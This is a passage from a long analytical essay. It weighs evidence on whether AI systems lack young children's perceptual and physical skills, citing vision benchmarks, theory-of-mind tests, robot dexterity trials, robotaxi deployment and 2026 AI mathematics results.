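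Outsiders have a harder time testing the vision of Qwen3.8-Max, the much larger model that Alibaba (2026) announced in August. The downloadable version handles only text, according to vLLM's guide to running it, *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, so outsiders would have to use Alibaba's online service.

### KidVis and the core knowledge benchmark

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models see as well as a six-year-old. It has ten tasks with 50 multiple-choice questions each. In one, the model counts body parts in pictures where the number is wrong, such as a cat with five legs. In others, it finds numbers in order in a scrambled grid, picks the missing piece of a jigsaw, or follows one of several tangled lines. Each task draws on two of six visual abilities, and the researchers average task scores to get a score for each ability.

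Three children aged 6 to 7 averaged 95.3. GPT-5 scored highest of the 20 models at 67.3, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65.5, and no open model scored above 39. GPT-5 came closest to the children on visual memory (82.0 against 96.4) and was furthest behind on tracking (48.0 against 95.8). On both tests, then, models had particular trouble following a line.

The multiple-choice format inflates the models' scores. The weakest models scored just under 25%, about what random guessing among four options would give. If GPT-5 guessed at random whenever it couldn't answer a question, it could answer about (67.3 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 56% of them. The same correction lowers the children's score only slightly, to 94%.

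Models often answered that the five-legged cat had four legs. Wang and colleagues infer that the models rely more on prior knowledge of cats than on the picture. This seems right, so a test of visual perception should avoid familiar objects or alter them.

Wang and colleagues also claim that making models larger hardly improves basic vision. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the score rose from 34.3 at 4 billion parameters to 38.6 at 8 billion, then fell to 36.3 at 30 billion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 30-billion model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it isn't simply a bigger version of the 8-billion model. Larger models from the same family mostly did better on BabyVision, scoring 13.1% at 8 billion, 17.4% at 32 billion and 22.2% at 235 billion. Those gains are still small for the increase in size, and much smaller than what the 27B models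 gained in four months with no increase in size.

The broadest test of the core knowledge hypothesis on models came a year earlier. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about 12 abilities from developmental psychology, ranging from object permanence, which infants have, to understanding other people's intentions. They tested 230 models, each with 11 different prompts. The models did worse on the abilities children acquire early than on those they acquire later. Larger models did better on the later abilities but improved much less, or not at all, on the early ones.

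They also made altered versions of some questions, with a small change to the picture that reverses the right answer. A model that understands the situation should get both versions right, while one that relies on what usually goes with such a picture will get the altered one wrong. Larger models were not steadily better at getting both right. Of the picture tests described here, this one probably gives the early view its best support, because it compares early and late abilities across so many models. But all of those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the more recent jump on BabyVision shows that such results can go out of date within months.

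### Expecting physical events and understanding beliefs

Testing whether a model expects a hidden object to go on existing takes more than a still picture, so researchers have adapted the looking-time experiments that psychologists use with infants to models that predict video. They prepare two nearly identical clips, one of which shows something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The model predicts each clip as it plays, and the researchers treat its prediction error as a measure of surprise, without needing an answer in words. They count the pair as correct if the error is larger for the impossible clip, so guessing gives 50%.

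In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido and colleagues at Meta used this method to test V-JEPA, the predecessor of the V-JEPA 2 system that Aw and colleagues compared with their own. V-JEPA got 98% of the pairs right on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. Multimodal language models, which had to judge the clips in words, scored close to chance.

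Several of the same researchers then helped make a harder set, IntPhys 2 (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), with more varied and realistic scenes. It tests whether a model expects objects to go on existing, keep their shape and colour, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another. People scored almost perfectly, but most models, including those that predict video, scored at or near chance. The high score on the earlier set had apparently depended on its simple scenes. Infants keep these expectations in an untidy room, so the harder set is the better guide to whether a model has them. These published scores, too, are for models from 2025.

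Models have done better on written tests of understanding other people's beliefs. Kosinski (2024) wrote 40 false-belief tasks, like the one with the puppet and the marble, for *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. To pass a task, a model had to answer all eight versions of it correctly, including some in which the person's belief is true. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks in 2023, about as many as a six-year-old would, while models from before late 2022 passed none.

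Small changes to such stories could still make a model fail. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, described a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that someone who couldn't see inside would think the bag held chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that the person looking at it would believe the label.

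A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 did badly when asked whether someone who made a tactless remark knew the fact that made it tactless. It usually replied that there wasn't enough information. It did well when asked which answer was more likely, so it had probably drawn the right inference the first time without committing to it.

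These models are now old, and belief stories have lost much of their value as a test of what machines lack. The stories also leave out part of what a child does. A model reads that Sam left the room before Ben moved the ball, whereas a four-year-old watching it happen has to notice who could see what. If a model passed the written test but failed the same test on video, its weakness would be in perception, not in its grasp of beliefs.

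### Object recognition after 2012

Naming the object in a photograph was once a standard example of an early skill that machines couldn't learn. From 2010, researchers measured progress on it with a yearly contest using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs trained on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and had five guesses for each new one. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep neural network that missed the right answer about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the next best entry. By 2015 the best networks had error rates below 4%. Karpathy, who had trained himself on the categories to provide a human comparison, missed about 5%.

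A skill that had resisted decades of work therefore went from poor to superhuman on its main test in three years. The low scores of 2011 were a bad guide to how soon models would do well on the test, but a better guide to how hard vision itself would be. Barbu and colleagues gave evidence of that remaining difficulty in 2019 with ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, such as a chair lying on its back. Networks that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it. BabyVision may be following the same pattern, with scores rising quickly before anyone knows how much of a child's visual ability the models have gained.

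### How these tests can mislead

A model may see more than it can put into words. Chen and colleagues tested this by adapting 280 of their questions for models that generate images, which had to mark the answer on the picture. The best, Nano Banana Pro, scored only 18.3%, and none of the three models solved any of the mazes, so drawing the answer didn't reveal much hidden ability. But these weren't the models that had taken the original test, and a model may draw badly for reasons unrelated to what it sees. A cleaner experiment would have one model answer the same questions both in words and by pointing. A much higher score by pointing would show that the model had trouble putting its answers into words.

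Image resolution may explain some failures. Many models shrink a large picture or cut it into patches before processing it, which can blur a thin line into its neighbour. Wang and colleagues made all their pictures at least 2,048 pixels wide and high, but a model may not use every pixel. Researchers can check for this problem by thickening the lines or enlarging the relevant part and running the item again. A large improvement would mean that the model can follow the line when the image is clear enough. Some of the gain from code may come from this effect, since a program can easily enlarge part of a picture.

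The samples of children are also small. Three children are too few to show how much six-year-olds differ, although a gap of 28 points is probably too wide for chance to explain. BabyVision's pilot had 80 children but only 20 items. A model that would get 50% on a very long test will score below 39% or above 61% on a random 20 items about a third of the time, because the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 points. So a claim such as "better than a three-year-old but worse than a six-year-old" is rather uncertain. If the samples are too small, the ages that models are matched to will change when someone repeats the study at another school or with other items. Larger collections of children's results, such as those behind LEVANTE-bench, should help.

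Developers may train their models for the test, which would inflate scores. The BabyVision items are public, and anyone can collect more of the same types, as Chen and colleagues did. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists that model's training data and methods as undisclosed, so outsiders can't use them to rule this out, but they can check whether scores on other tests also rose. Between the two 27B models, Qwen's own figures for BabyVision without code rose by 36.8 points. Over the same period, scores rose from 84.1% to 85.9% on RealWorldQA, a test of everyday perception, and from 62.5% to 65.5% on ERQA, which Qwen lists under embodied intelligence.

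So the jump was quite narrow. That would fit with Qwen having trained the model on many visual puzzles, though it doesn't prove it. RealWorldQA also has less room for improvement than BabyVision had, but ERQA has plenty. Running both models on KidVis would be a good check, because it has some similar tasks and comes from a different group. If the newer model gained 30 points there as well, it would be much easier to believe that its visual ability had improved in general.

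Finally, some of the "child" tasks are puzzles for older children or adults. KidVis includes reading a clock, which children usually learn at school, and a picture version of Sudoku. BabyVision includes folding a flat pattern into a cube and finding the shortest route on a metro map. The educated adults scored only 77.8% on the cube task and 80% on finding identical figures, which is surprisingly low for skills that supposedly develop before language. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* even lists counting hidden 3D blocks among the skills that people develop in their first months of life.

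Chen and colleagues write that three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly, but their own pilot suggests that children this age find many of them hard. The three-year-olds did worse than Gemini, which was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds and so can't have scored much above 80% on the 20 items.

Children's scores for each type of item would show which tasks are wrongly labelled as early-childhood skills. If most six-year-olds can follow a tangled line and a model can't, the model lacks an early-childhood capability. If most six-year-olds also fail to fold the cube, the model's failure on it belongs with the adult-level results and shouldn't count in favour of the early view. The pilot is too small to sort all 22 types this way. BabyVision's overall score is therefore good evidence of how a model's visual ability compares with an educated adult's, but rather weaker evidence of how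 it compares with a child's.

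## Testing robots on the physical skills of young children

When Moravec and Brooks called a child's skills hard, they mostly meant handling objects and moving around, which tests on a screen don't measure. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, Brooks proposed the manual dexterity of a six-year-old as a goal for AI. By that age, he writes, children can tie their shoelaces, eat with chopsticks, turn on taps, dress a doll and safely pick up a cat. He thought no robot at the time could do any of these things in a new place with objects it had never seen.

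### What a robot test has to measure

Brooks wanted to judge robots by competence, meaning what they can do in general, because a single performance can mislead. We can safely assume that a child who folds one towel could fold a different towel on a different table, but a video of a robot folding a towel doesn't justify the same assumption. *X2Real* (2026) argues that testers of general-purpose robots therefore need to vary the skills, objects, rooms and instructions rather than rely on one success rate for a few fixed tasks. Such tests tend to be small because laboratories have few robots and few places to try them.

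A useful score also counts only the attempts a robot completes without human help, and is reported with the time they took. Reliability over hours matters too, because a robot that succeeds at 95% of its tasks will complete twenty in a row only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), assuming the failures are independent. Most published tests score separate attempts, with a person tidying up in between, so they provide little evidence of whether a robot could do housework for a whole afternoon.

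### From camera images to movements

Most of the robots discussed here run a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements. A simple example is the SO-101, a cheap robot arm with five joints and a gripper, one camera on the wrist and another beside the arm. The model receives the latest picture from each camera and an instruction such as "put the cube in the drawer". It outputs six numbers, a target position for each joint and one for the gripper. Motors move the arm towards those targets, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or time runs out. Many models output a short series of targets at once, which makes the movement smoother. A robot with two larger arms may need 14 numbers.

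Developers usually start with a network already trained on text and images, then train it further on recordings from many robots. To teach it a new task, a person steers the robot through the task by remote control, often hundreds of times. The network learns to output the positions that the person chose when the cameras showed a similar scene. Roboticists call this last stage of training fine-tuning and the resulting controller a policy.

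### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set robots fifteen household tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five events. He demonstrated the tasks himself. Entries had to be uncut, normal-speed videos of a general-purpose robot working by itself, and the robot could take up to ten times as long as he had. Holson picked tasks that he thought would require new techniques, because robots at the time had almost no sense of touch, little control of individual fingers and a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres.

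Three months later, the robotics company Physical Intelligence published its attempt in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). It had fine-tuned its existing model, π0.6, on each task.

| Event | Best medal claimed | What the robot did | Why it missed gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doors | Gold | Went through a self-closing door with a lever handle | |
| Laundry | Silver | Turned a sock inside out | Its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve |
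| Tools | Gold | Unlocked a door with a key | |
| Fingertips | Silver | Used a dog-waste bag | It could peel an orange only with a metal tool |
| Wet jobs | Gold | Washed a greasy pan with a sponge | |

The robot also made a peanut butter sandwich, which the company considered harder than using the key, though Holson had ranked it lower. On average, the policies succeeded in 52% of attempts and completed 72% of the steps. Most tasks needed under nine hours of new recordings, and the sock needed about eight. The company also fine-tuned a vision-language model that had never trained on robot data. It completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% of the steps, so the earlier robot training evidently mattered a great deal.

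Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks, apparently including the orange. Its key task was also easier than Holson's. Under his rules, someone drops the keys into the robot's hand and the robot must line up the right one without putting them down, but Physical Intelligence had its robot pick the key up from a table. In a later post, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson listed a one-handed version of the key task as still unclaimed, along with the dress shirt, the orange peeled without a tool and one of the doors.

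These results are impressive, but they come from the company that built the robot, and the 52% success rate is far below a child's on most of these tasks. Holson told Scientific American that the same policy might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He then set harder tasks, such as catching an egg and putting on a duvet cover, and described the state of robotics as "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". The comparison seems fair for what a robot can do after practice, but a three-year-old doesn't need hundreds of guided attempts to handle a new object.

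### Independent tests in 2026

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test so far, which compared eight AI systems controlling robots at 124 sites, mostly in Asia, including offices, libraries, homes, food courts and factories. Five of the systems were vision-language-action models and three were general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). Between 17 September and 28 October, paid operators made up tasks from whatever was at hand, gave each task to two systems in turn, and scored them without knowing which was which.

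When the systems had not practised the specific task, none succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six categories, which included picking things up, opening and closing things, and handling cloth. Success fell from 30.7% on the tasks that operators rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest. On average, the general models made at least as much progress as the specialised ones, a surprising result that is relevant to whether language training helps robots.

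Some of the same models did far better after fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, fine-tuned the five specialised models on them and tested each model 25 times per task.

| Robot | Best average success after 100 demonstrations per task |
| --- | --- |
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | 82.4% |
| Franka, a research arm | 84.0% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | 93.6% |
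| Unitree G1, a walking humanoid | 0% |

The jump from 13% to over 80% overstates the benefit of practice because the tasks were different. The higher figures also come from tasks that operators had demonstrated with the same robot in the same place as the test. Even then, performance was uneven. One model opened a drawer on every attempt but never got a marker into its holder, while another placed the marker 88% of the time but never opened the drawer.

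Robot policies seem to lose much of their skill when the task, surroundings or robot changes. *LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoids, found that a leading policy's success rate fell from 80.2% on tasks it had trained on to 25.2% on new ones. When the surroundings were also new, the best of twelve policies succeeded 15.5% of the time. A child has no comparable trouble using someone else's spoon, but in *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026), a policy that inserted a pipe 93.3% of the time succeeded only once in ten attempts on a second arm of the same model.

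The outside tests leave out some of the strongest systems. Nguyen and colleagues tested π0.5, an older model than the one Physical Intelligence used for the Olympics, and companies may have better unreleased models. The operators' tasks also weren't a sample of what six-year-olds do, and nobody gave the same tasks to children. So 13% is a good estimate of what available models can do in unfamiliar places, but a rougher guide to how far the best robot is behind a child.

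### Steering the same robot by remote control

When a robot drops a cup, the cause may be its hand, its cameras or its policy. Researchers can narrow down the cause by having a person steer the same robot through the same task. If the person succeeds, the hand and motors must be good enough, and the fault is more likely in the policy or its training.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten policies with expert operators on 18 real tasks, using three kinds of two-armed robot. The tasks included hanging up mugs, plugging in a charger, packing a backpack and putting the cap on a pen. The expert operators succeeded every time, while the best policy succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 attempts. The difference can nearly disappear on one simple task with plenty of practice, as *Teleopit* (2026) found with a humanoid putting a bottle in a box.

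| Test | Person steering the robot | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *RoboDojo*, 18 real tasks | 100% | 12.8% |
| *RoboDojo*, 42 simulated tasks, July | 76.0% | 8.8% |
| *Teleopit*, bottle into a box | 96% | 90% and 95%, for two policies |

So today's grippers could do much more than they do under today's policies, at least on tasks like these. The 100% needs careful interpretation, though, because the operators had each steered robots for more than 1,500 hours and had helped record the training data. The test was therefore very unlikely to include a task they found impossible. They also brought an adult's knowledge, including years of experience of how mugs and pens feel. A six-year-old operator would be a better comparison for finding out what early-childhood skills alone contribute.

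Remote-control tests also show where hardware still limits robots. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people picked up a pen with their bare hands in about 7 seconds, while the best remote-control method took 31. Both succeeded in all 40 attempts, so the robot's body could do the task, but at less than a quarter of human speed.

Scores on the simulated half of *RoboDojo* have risen a great deal since July. *XPolicyLab* (2026) reports that the best policy had reached 14.9% by 4 August. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard of 24 October, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 22.5% and the paper's own system scored 84.4%. Human operators scored 76.0%, but they had to steer the simulated robot through a headset, which is awkward. On the precision tasks they managed only 64%, compared with the new system's 91.5%. The new system still trailed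 them, with 72.3% to their 87.8%, on the tasks that test whether a policy can cope with new backgrounds, lighting and clutter. Chen and colleagues had found in July that such changes cut one leading policy's score from 22.0 to 1.6.

A rise from 8.8% to 84.4% in under four months suggests that low robot scores may not indicate lasting difficulty. But a simulator allows exact resets and easy repetition, and it simplifies friction, soft materials and sensor noise. The October result would be much stronger evidence if the same system did as well on the 18 real tasks.

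### Brooks's case for touch

Brooks would expect success in simulation to carry over poorly. His 2025 argument starts from speech, images and text, where learning from large amounts of data has worked best. For each of these, he says, people had already developed ways of recording the signal that kept what a human listener, viewer or reader needs. Telephone engineers, for example, had done this for speech. No one has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

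He then argues that dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Companies such as Tesla and Figure planned to train their humanoids mainly on video of people at work. Brooks concludes that they are collecting the wrong data. He also thinks they may be training robots to learn the wrong thing, because people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go, whereas a policy maps sensor readings directly to the next movement.

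Holson's tasks were an early test of this argument. Brooks, who works with Holson, had pointed to the fifteen tasks as things any eight-year-old can do and humanoid robots can't. Physical Intelligence's robots then did most of them using cameras alone. Holson had assumed that the key and peanut butter tasks would need force sensing, and told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. A wrist camera can show a rubber fingertip bending or a slice of bread sinking under the knife, and the policy can learn to respond.

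The claim that visual data "alone can't possibly be enough" looks too strong for many household tasks. The match experiment suggests a weaker claim, since the woman did eventually light the match. Vision may often be enough to finish a task slowly, while touch may make handling fast and reliable. That would fit a robot that washes a pan but succeeds only about half the time across its tasks. It would also fit the tasks still unclaimed, several of which require fingers to work where a camera can't easily see.

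Two experiments suggest that touch helps even when it only improves the demonstrations. In *The Missing Touch* (2026), operators rolled a peg with a remote-controlled robot, with or without a device that let them feel where the peg pressed on the robot's fingers. A policy trained on the demonstrations with touch succeeded in 12 of 13 attempts, compared with 12 of 19 for the policy trained without it. The sample is small, but the policy trained with touch was also faster and moved more like a person. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) claims that its operators reached human-level dexterity at moving objects within a robot hand. It trained policies on 50 demonstrations per task and reports that in one task the only failures came while driving a nail into foam, where the hand has to keep applying force, which is roughly where Brooks would expect trouble.

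### Scarce data and scarce money

Physical Intelligence attributes Moravec's paradox to a shortage of data on physical skills, which people can't easily put into words. The model without robot training failed, while policies given 100 local demonstrations succeeded, and both results support this explanation.

If the company is right, the important question is how much data a general skill takes. Holson estimates that each step towards generality, such as coping with other socks or other tables, needs about ten times as much data. Starting from nine hours for one task, three such steps would take 9,000 hours, which a hundred operators could record in a little over two weeks. Six steps would take nine million hours, or about 4,500 people working for a year. No one knows how many steps there are, so collecting the data could be cheap or could be a large industrial project. The calculation assumes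 that each task starts from scratch, but pre-training seems to let robots carry skills over from one task to another.

Recording training data is also getting faster. In *TouchBridge* (2026), people did tasks with their own hands while wearing a recording device, which was seven times as fast as steering a robot by remote control. Policies trained on these recordings succeeded 72.5% of the time, nearly as often as policies trained on remote-control recordings (77.5%).

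Lower investment could also explain the slow progress. Robot companies have to buy the robots and pay for almost every hour of data they collect. But researchers have worked on robot hands since 1961, when Heinrich Ernst's arm at MIT stacked blocks, and Brooks notes that no hand with jointed fingers has proved robust enough for industrial work. A lack of money doesn't easily explain sixty years of trouble with a part that manufacturers would have wanted to buy. The recent spending on humanoids should help show which explanation is right. If success in unfamiliar homes levels off while practised tasks keep improving, something is missing from the sensors or the learning method.

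Current evidence seems to favour scarce data as the main cause of failure on simple gripper tasks, with touch and hardware mattering more for fine work with the fingers. But needing so much data is itself a difficulty. A child who has learned to handle one sock can handle others without ten times as much practice, and the scarcity of robot data doesn't explain how.

### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn a working demonstration into a reliable service. Robot cars drove a mock city course in 2007, in the US defence agency DARPA's Urban Challenge. Google's project, which became Waymo, had cars driving on public roads in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless service in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, but Holson told Scientific American that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

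Waymo's robotaxi service reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It expanded again in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive, which is more a business problem than a sign of weak driving.

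This history is both discouraging and encouraging for household robots. A physical skill can look almost solved for more than a decade while engineers deal with rare events, but the work can succeed, even without a robot that first learned everything a toddler knows. But Waymo still adds territory one area at a time, whereas a licensed driver can drive in a city they've never visited.

Driving and housework differ too much for a simple comparison to be reliable. A car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and it succeeds by not touching things. Roads have standard markings and rules, while every kitchen is laid out differently. But a driving error can kill someone, so a car must be far more reliable before people will let it drive unsupervised. A robot that drops one sock in fifty could still be useful, which may shorten the wait for household robots. However, a heavy robot that walks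 on two legs around small children would also have to meet a high safety standard.

### How far the results support the early view

Robot tests are good evidence that machines still lack early-childhood skills. No published system comes near a six-year-old at ordinary chores in an unfamiliar house, even when the robot's hands are good enough for a person to do many of those chores by remote control.

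The tests give much weaker support to the early view's further claim that these skills make up most of the remaining work. A low success rate measures how well robots perform now, and scores in *RoboDojo*'s simulator show how quickly that can change. Robot tests also don't measure how much work remains on research or long projects, so they can't show by themselves that the physical skills are the larger share.

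The pattern of failures also fits the learning view at least as well. After a hundred demonstrations, robots do many jobs competently in the room where they were trained, but they fail when the room, the task or even the arm changes. If robots lacked a particular toddler skill, such as gripping or pouring, we would expect them to fail at it even after practice. The humanoid's score of zero and the unclaimed fingertip tasks look like failures of this kind. Most of the other failures look more like an inability to transfer skills to new settings, and people make such transfers at every age.

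To distinguish between these views, researchers could put one robot in a hundred homes it had never seen, with no demonstrations from those homes, and have it do twenty ordinary chores in each without help. A second visit a month later would show whether it had learned from the first. If companies could get robots to pass the first visit just by collecting more data, the early view would lose its best remaining evidence. If robots improved at the chores they had practised in each home but started from nothing in the next, the learning view would gain support.

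## Testing systems on adult-level reasoning and work

AI systems' results on adult-level work varied widely in 2026. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical papers by an unreleased model, some with claims that would make a human mathematician famous. Earlier that year, agents built on a leading model spent six days on two machine learning research questions and wrote papers that experts firmly rejected. The late view could explain both results.

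### Closed problems and open-ended work

Narayanan distinguishes closed domains from open ones. In closed domains such as chess, the rules are complete and answers are usually quick to check. In open domains such as law or running a company, nobody can list all the rules, and experts often disagree about the answer. He argues in AI as Normal Technology that many researchers forget this distinction when they generalise from chess to science or government, and he suspects there may be no single skill called reasoning.

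Open domains also lack verifiers, the quick and accurate checks that developers need when they train a model by reward. A proof checker or a set of software tests can often score an attempt in seconds. A legal brief gets at most one ruling, months later, and the judge may have decided the case on other grounds. Judging a research programme can take a decade. A company that ran 10,000 copies of a model on year-long projects would collect only 10,000 final scores a year. People who hold the late view therefore expect machines to take longest to learn to have original ideas, judge which problems are worth solving, and stay reliable over months of work.

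The weak point in this argument is that people also get very few verdicts. A senior scientist may have led only twenty projects, and many lawyers never find out which of their arguments persuaded the judge. If people acquire good judgement from so little feedback, a lack of verifiers explains why today's training methods struggle, but it doesn't show that judgement is hard for every kind of learner. This favours the learning view over the late view. There are also tasks that no one can do well. Narayanan mentions predicting stock prices and picking hit songs, and a system could match people across the full range of tasks without being able to do either.

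### A model that knows nothing after 1900

In July 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described to the podcaster Lex Fridman a test of whether AI can produce original ideas. Researchers would train a model only on what people had written by 1900, then see whether it could come up with special and general relativity, as Einstein did in 1905 and 1915. The test is attractive because the problem was still open in 1900, but physicists now know the answer and can grade the attempt.

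It would be hard to test properly whether a model trained only on pre-1900 text could discover relativity. A single misdated scan or a modern editor's footnote could leak the answer. The prompt could also leak it, because someone who asks the model to reconcile Maxwell's equations with Newton's mechanics has already done part of Einstein's work. And far less text survives from before 1900 than the 30 trillion tokens that go into a current model, so the model might fail only because it had learned too little. The researchers would need a control, such as an ordinary university physics exam from the 1890s. If the model failed that too, its failure to discover relativity would not be evidence that it lacked originality.

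Passing the test would be excellent evidence that a machine can have deep original ideas. But nearly every physicist alive in 1900 would have failed it, so failing wouldn't show that a machine lacks anything a typical scientist has.

### Mathematics as a test of the late view

Mathematics offers an easier way to test for new ideas, because a proof can be original and checkable. The largest gain has been on FrontierMath, a set of problems from Epoch AI. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, contains research-level problems with definite answers that a computer can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

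The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. But the correction can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a 5% score on the whole tier would mean only about 9% (5 / 0.58) on the rest.

FrontierMath is still a closed test, since someone has already found each answer. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, asked for complete proofs of ten problems that leading specialists had solved but not published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that all the models together had solved "maybe eight" of the ten. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle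 to foretell their own future*, he said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", with errors buried deep in tedious calculations.

OpenAI then moved on to problems that nobody had solved. In May, one of its models disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture that, among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. Each of the ten problems had been open for at least ten years, and Quartz (2026) reports that every proof came with a complete version in Lean.

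Lean is a programming language for proofs. The author writes the theorem and each step of the argument as code, and a small trusted program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The word "sorry" marks a skipped step, and OpenAI's ten proofs didn't contain it. But Lean can't check whether the coded theorem matches the author's English description, so a person still has to compare them. It also can't check scholarship, the subject of the complaints in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

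### The 722 manuscripts and what followed

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

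One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, and no one had previously ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, said that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

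OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised 14 more. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

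| Claim by OpenAI in 2026 | Announced | Checking so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten long-open problems | August | Lean proofs of all ten |
| A case of the Navier–Stokes problem, on fluid motion | 8 September | A Lean proof that differs from the written one |
| 722 manuscripts | 6 October | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results; 3 manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | Lean proof of a slightly weaker but sufficient result; expert review still under way on 7 November |
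| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, from physics | 26 October | OpenAI has not released the proof |

The Navier–Stokes entry shows that a Lean proof can leave questions open. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The same article says a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced of the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof before releasing it.

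The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be satisfied by setting each of its *n* variables to true or false. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, there is a constant *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. OpenAI's model produced an algorithm whose running time is claimed to grow more slowly than 2^(*cn*) for every *c* greater than zero. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, are organising the review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Anthropic has also announced a disproof, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. As of 7 November, *Exponential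 Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) described the claim as unsettled.

### What the mathematics does to the late view

These results are strong evidence against the strong form of the late view, in which machines can recombine what people know but can't add to it. Even if every result in the October release without a Lean proof turned out to be wrong, about 150 main results would remain, assuming that each of the 372 groups has one main result and that the Lean statements match OpenAI's claims.

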